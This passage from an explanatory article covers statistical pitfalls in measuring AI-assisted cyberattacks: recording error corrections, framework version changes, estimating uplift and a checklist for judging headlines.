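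In either case, readers need to know how much attacks by other groups grew. CrowdStrike reports a 38% rise in activity by China-linked groups, and a CrowdStrike blog post (2026) reports a 130% rise in incidents linked to North Korea. These figures show that large increases are common in CrowdStrike's data, but neither works as a baseline because some of those groups use AI too.

### How recording errors create a trend

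A database can show a false trend even if everybody reports its figures accurately. Two numbers describe the errors in its records. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of AI-involved cases that investigators record as such. Specificity (Sp) is the share of other cases that they correctly don't record as involving AI. If the true share of attacks involving AI is p, the recorded share r will be:

r = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

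Suppose investigators examine 1,000 attacks in each of two years, and AI is involved in 300 of them each year. Specificity stays at 0.98, but sensitivity rises from 0.4 to 0.7 because investigators get better at recognising AI.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that involved AI | 300 | 300 |
| Of these, recorded as involving AI | 120 | 210 |
| Other attacks wrongly recorded as involving AI | 14 | 14 |
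| Recorded share | 13.4% | 22.4% |

A headline could truthfully say that recorded AI attacks had risen 67%, though attackers had changed nothing.

If analysts know the sensitivity and specificity, they can recover the true share with a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

p = (r + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This gives (0.134 − 0.02) / 0.38 = 0.30 for the first year and (0.224 − 0.02) / 0.68 = 0.30 for the second, which removes the false trend.

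Analysts have to use the right sensitivity for each year. If they measured it only in the first year and used that value, 0.4, for both years, the corrected share in the second year would be 54%, which would make the false trend much worse.

Measuring sensitivity requires a set of attacks known to have involved AI, and there are few of those. If investigators tested themselves on 50 such attacks and recognised AI in 20, their sensitivity would be 0.4, with a 95% interval from about 0.26 to 0.54. The corrected share for the first year could then be anywhere from 22% to 47%. The one-in-fifty random sample suggested earlier for the long form would be too small to measure sensitivity. Out of 1,000 attacks it would contain 20, of which about six would involve AI, so a database would have to pool several years or check many more cases.

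Cases confirmed by provider notices or recovered chats are easier to collect, but they aren't typical. An attacker who leaves chats on an open server probably leaves other traces too. Investigators would recognise AI use in these cases more often than usual, so the sensitivity estimate would be too high and the corrected share of AI-assisted attacks too low. A high kappa shows only that coders agree with each other, so sensitivity still has to be tested.

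Sensitivity can also rise because attackers change. Agents leave more traces than chatbots, so if attackers switch from chatbots to agents, investigators will recognise more AI use even if their methods haven't improved. Analysts should therefore measure sensitivity separately for each level of involvement. They should also keep cases marked "unknown" in the total and treat them as not recorded. If they drop these cases, the recorded share will rise whenever coders become more cautious about answering "none found".

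### When the categories change

Changes to a framework can also break a series. In version 19 of ATT&CK, MITRE split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment and revoked the technique Impair Defenses (T1562). MITRE revokes an entry when another replaces it, and deprecates an entry when there is no replacement.

This matters a lot for Anthropic's data, which uses version 18 and where 84.4% of accounts used AI for defence evasion and 54.9% for Impair Defenses. If Anthropic mapped next year's accounts to the current version, a comparison by name would show both figures falling to zero.

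Adding the figures for the two new tactics wouldn't fix the first figure. Suppose 70 of 100 accounts used AI for Stealth, 55 used it for Defense Impairment, and 41 of them did both. The two figures add up to 125, but only 84 accounts used AI for either. An analyst can continue the old series only by going back to the accounts and counting each one once.

The usual repair is a crosswalk, a table that lists what happened to each old category:

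| Change | Example from version 19 | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| One entry replaced by another | Default Credentials, for industrial systems, now a sub-technique of Insecure Credentials | Translate old records automatically |
| One category split in two | Defense Evasion | Count cases in either new category to continue the old series, and re-code old cases to extend the new ones back |
| New category | Query Public AI Services | Re-read old cases, or start the series at the release date |
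| Category dropped without a replacement | Any deprecated entry | End the series, and say so |

MITRE publishes a machine-readable list of the changes between versions 18.1 and 19.0, so a program can do much of the translation. But even simple replacements can change the number of techniques counted. Nine techniques for industrial systems became sub-techniques of five others. An analyst who counts only top-level techniques would previously have counted two for an attacker who used both default and hard-coded passwords, but would now count one.

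Splitting a category takes more work because somebody has to reread the old cases, though a sample is often enough. Suppose coders reread a random 100 of the 400 cases in an old category and assign 60 to one new category and 40 to the other. The best estimate for all 400 is then 240 and 160, give or take about 33 cases. The analyst should also have the coders classify one full year of cases under both versions to show how much of any jump comes from the new definitions.

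A change in coding rules can distort a trend. Verizon's report puts network devices, such as routers and firewalls, at 5% of breaches this year, a little over three times last year's 1.5% under the same rule. The previous edition gave last year's figure as 0.3%, before Verizon changed how it codes remote access to these devices. Comparing the figures originally published in the two editions would suggest a 17-fold rise.

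The other example is stolen credentials, which fell from 22% of first entry points to 13%. This year, Verizon added pretexting, in which an attacker tricks someone in a live conversation, to its list of entry points. Some cases that would previously have counted as stolen credentials now count as pretexting. Without the addition, the figure would have been 16%, so the new category accounts for a third of the apparent fall. Vulnerabilities would still have been the most common entry point.

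### Estimating what AI added

A corrected and unbroken series would show how often attackers use AI, but not what they gain from it. To estimate uplift, an analyst has to find a substitute for what would have happened without AI, and each substitute depends on an assumption that could be wrong.

The simplest baseline is the same group before it adopted AI. This keeps the group's skill and goals roughly constant, but other things change over time. For example, CrowdStrike tracks breakout time, which is how long intruders take to move to a second system. The average for criminal groups fell from 98 minutes in 2021 to 84, 62, 48 and then 29 in 2025. If a group adopted AI at the start of 2025 and followed the average, AI would seem to have cut its breakout time by 19 minutes. But the average had already been falling by about 21% a year, and at that rate it would have reached 38 minutes in 2025.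 AI is one possible explanation for the remaining nine minutes, but attackers may also have used more stolen passwords, or the mix of groups may have changed.

Analysts can allow for such trends by adding a comparison group. Suppose a group takes ten hours from first access to data theft before it adopts an agent, and four hours afterwards. Over the same period, similar groups with no known AI use go from ten hours to seven. Subtracting their three-hour improvement from the first group's six-hour improvement gives an estimated uplift of three hours. This estimate assumes that, without the agent, the first group would have improved as much as the others did.

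The adoption date is a weak point of this method. Analysts usually know only when they first detected AI use, which may be months after it began. In that case, part of the "before" period already includes AI use, and the estimate will be too small. It will also be too small if the comparison groups use AI without anyone noticing. It could be too large if the group hired better hackers in the month it adopted AI.

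Account bans allow a comparison of a group's activity before and after it loses access to a model. If the group's intrusions slow down for a few weeks after a ban, that is some evidence of what the model had contributed. The comparison works only if the group can't quickly switch to another provider or an open model, so a ban that changes nothing doesn't show that AI was useless.

When there are no records of a group before it adopted AI, analysts can match operations that used AI with similar ones that didn't. The invented figures in the table show why matching matters.

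| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Operations by skilled groups | 80, of which 40% succeed | 20, of which 35% succeed |
| Operations by novices | 20, of which 10% succeed | 80, of which 8% succeed |
| Overall success rate | 34% | 13.4% |

The overall gap is about 21 percentage points, mostly because skilled groups carried out most of the AI-assisted operations. Among groups of the same skill, the gap is five or two points, depending on the skill level.

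Matched operations should also be similar in the victim's size, sector and defences, and in the year of the attack. Matching assumes that nothing else important differs, which would be wrong if, for example, the groups that adopt AI are also more determined. Analysts also should not match on anything that AI could have changed, such as the number of techniques. Anthropic's skill grades have this problem because they are based on what attackers did while using Claude. Matching on them could compare a novice who got a lot of help from Claude with real experts, which would hide the uplift.

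The third approach measures the hours of human work per target. It suits attacks in which AI saves labour without changing the outcome. Suppose a group needs nine hours per target without AI and an hour and a half with it. In a 45-hour week, one person could attack 30 targets instead of five. This estimate needs a realistic figure for the work without AI, which could come from the group's earlier intrusions or from professional testers given the same task and ordinary automated tools.

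It also assumes that the observer can see all the human work. A provider's logs include the time between two prompts, but not whether the attacker spent it reading the results, preparing another target or taking a break. If analysts treat only the typing as work, they will greatly overstate the labour saved. And a group that could attack six times as many companies may not do so, perhaps because it can't negotiate that many ransoms, so hours saved per target and extra victims need separate estimates.

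### Reading a claim that AI attacks are up

Anadolu Ajansı's *Yapay zeka destekli siber saldırılar 2026'da küresel çapta yüzde 56 arttı* (3 December 2026) reports in its headline that AI-supported cyberattacks rose 56% worldwide in 2026. The figure apparently comes from IBM's annual study of breach costs, since the article also cites IBM's average breach cost of $4.99 million. According to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, more than one in four organisations experienced an attack that used AI, up 56% from the year before. The share of organisations therefore rose from roughly 16% to just over 25%.

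IBM sampled 602 organisations that had suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, according to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*. The 56% rise is therefore in the share of breached organisations that reported such an attack, not in the number of attacks. The data covers only the first two months of 2026.

These questions catch most such problems:

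1. Does the original report contain the figure, and does it describe it in the same words as the headline?
2. What is the unit: attacks, attackers, victims, files, techniques or news stories?
3. What is the figure a share of, and did that total change?
4. Did somebody find evidence of AI in each case, or only know that the group uses it?
5. What counts as AI involvement? The headline of CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) uses "linked to", which could cover anything from a translated ransom note to an agent that ran the whole intrusion.
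6. Are attacks on AI systems, or malware that merely has "ChatGPT" in its name, in the same total?
7. How many cases did investigators examine for AI each year, and did they get better at finding it?
8. Did the definitions, the scoring or the version of the framework change?
9. Is the rise in per cent or in percentage points, and how many cases does it represent?
10. How much did attacks without AI rise over the same period?
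11. If the claim is that AI made attackers more effective, what did the authors use as the outcome without it?
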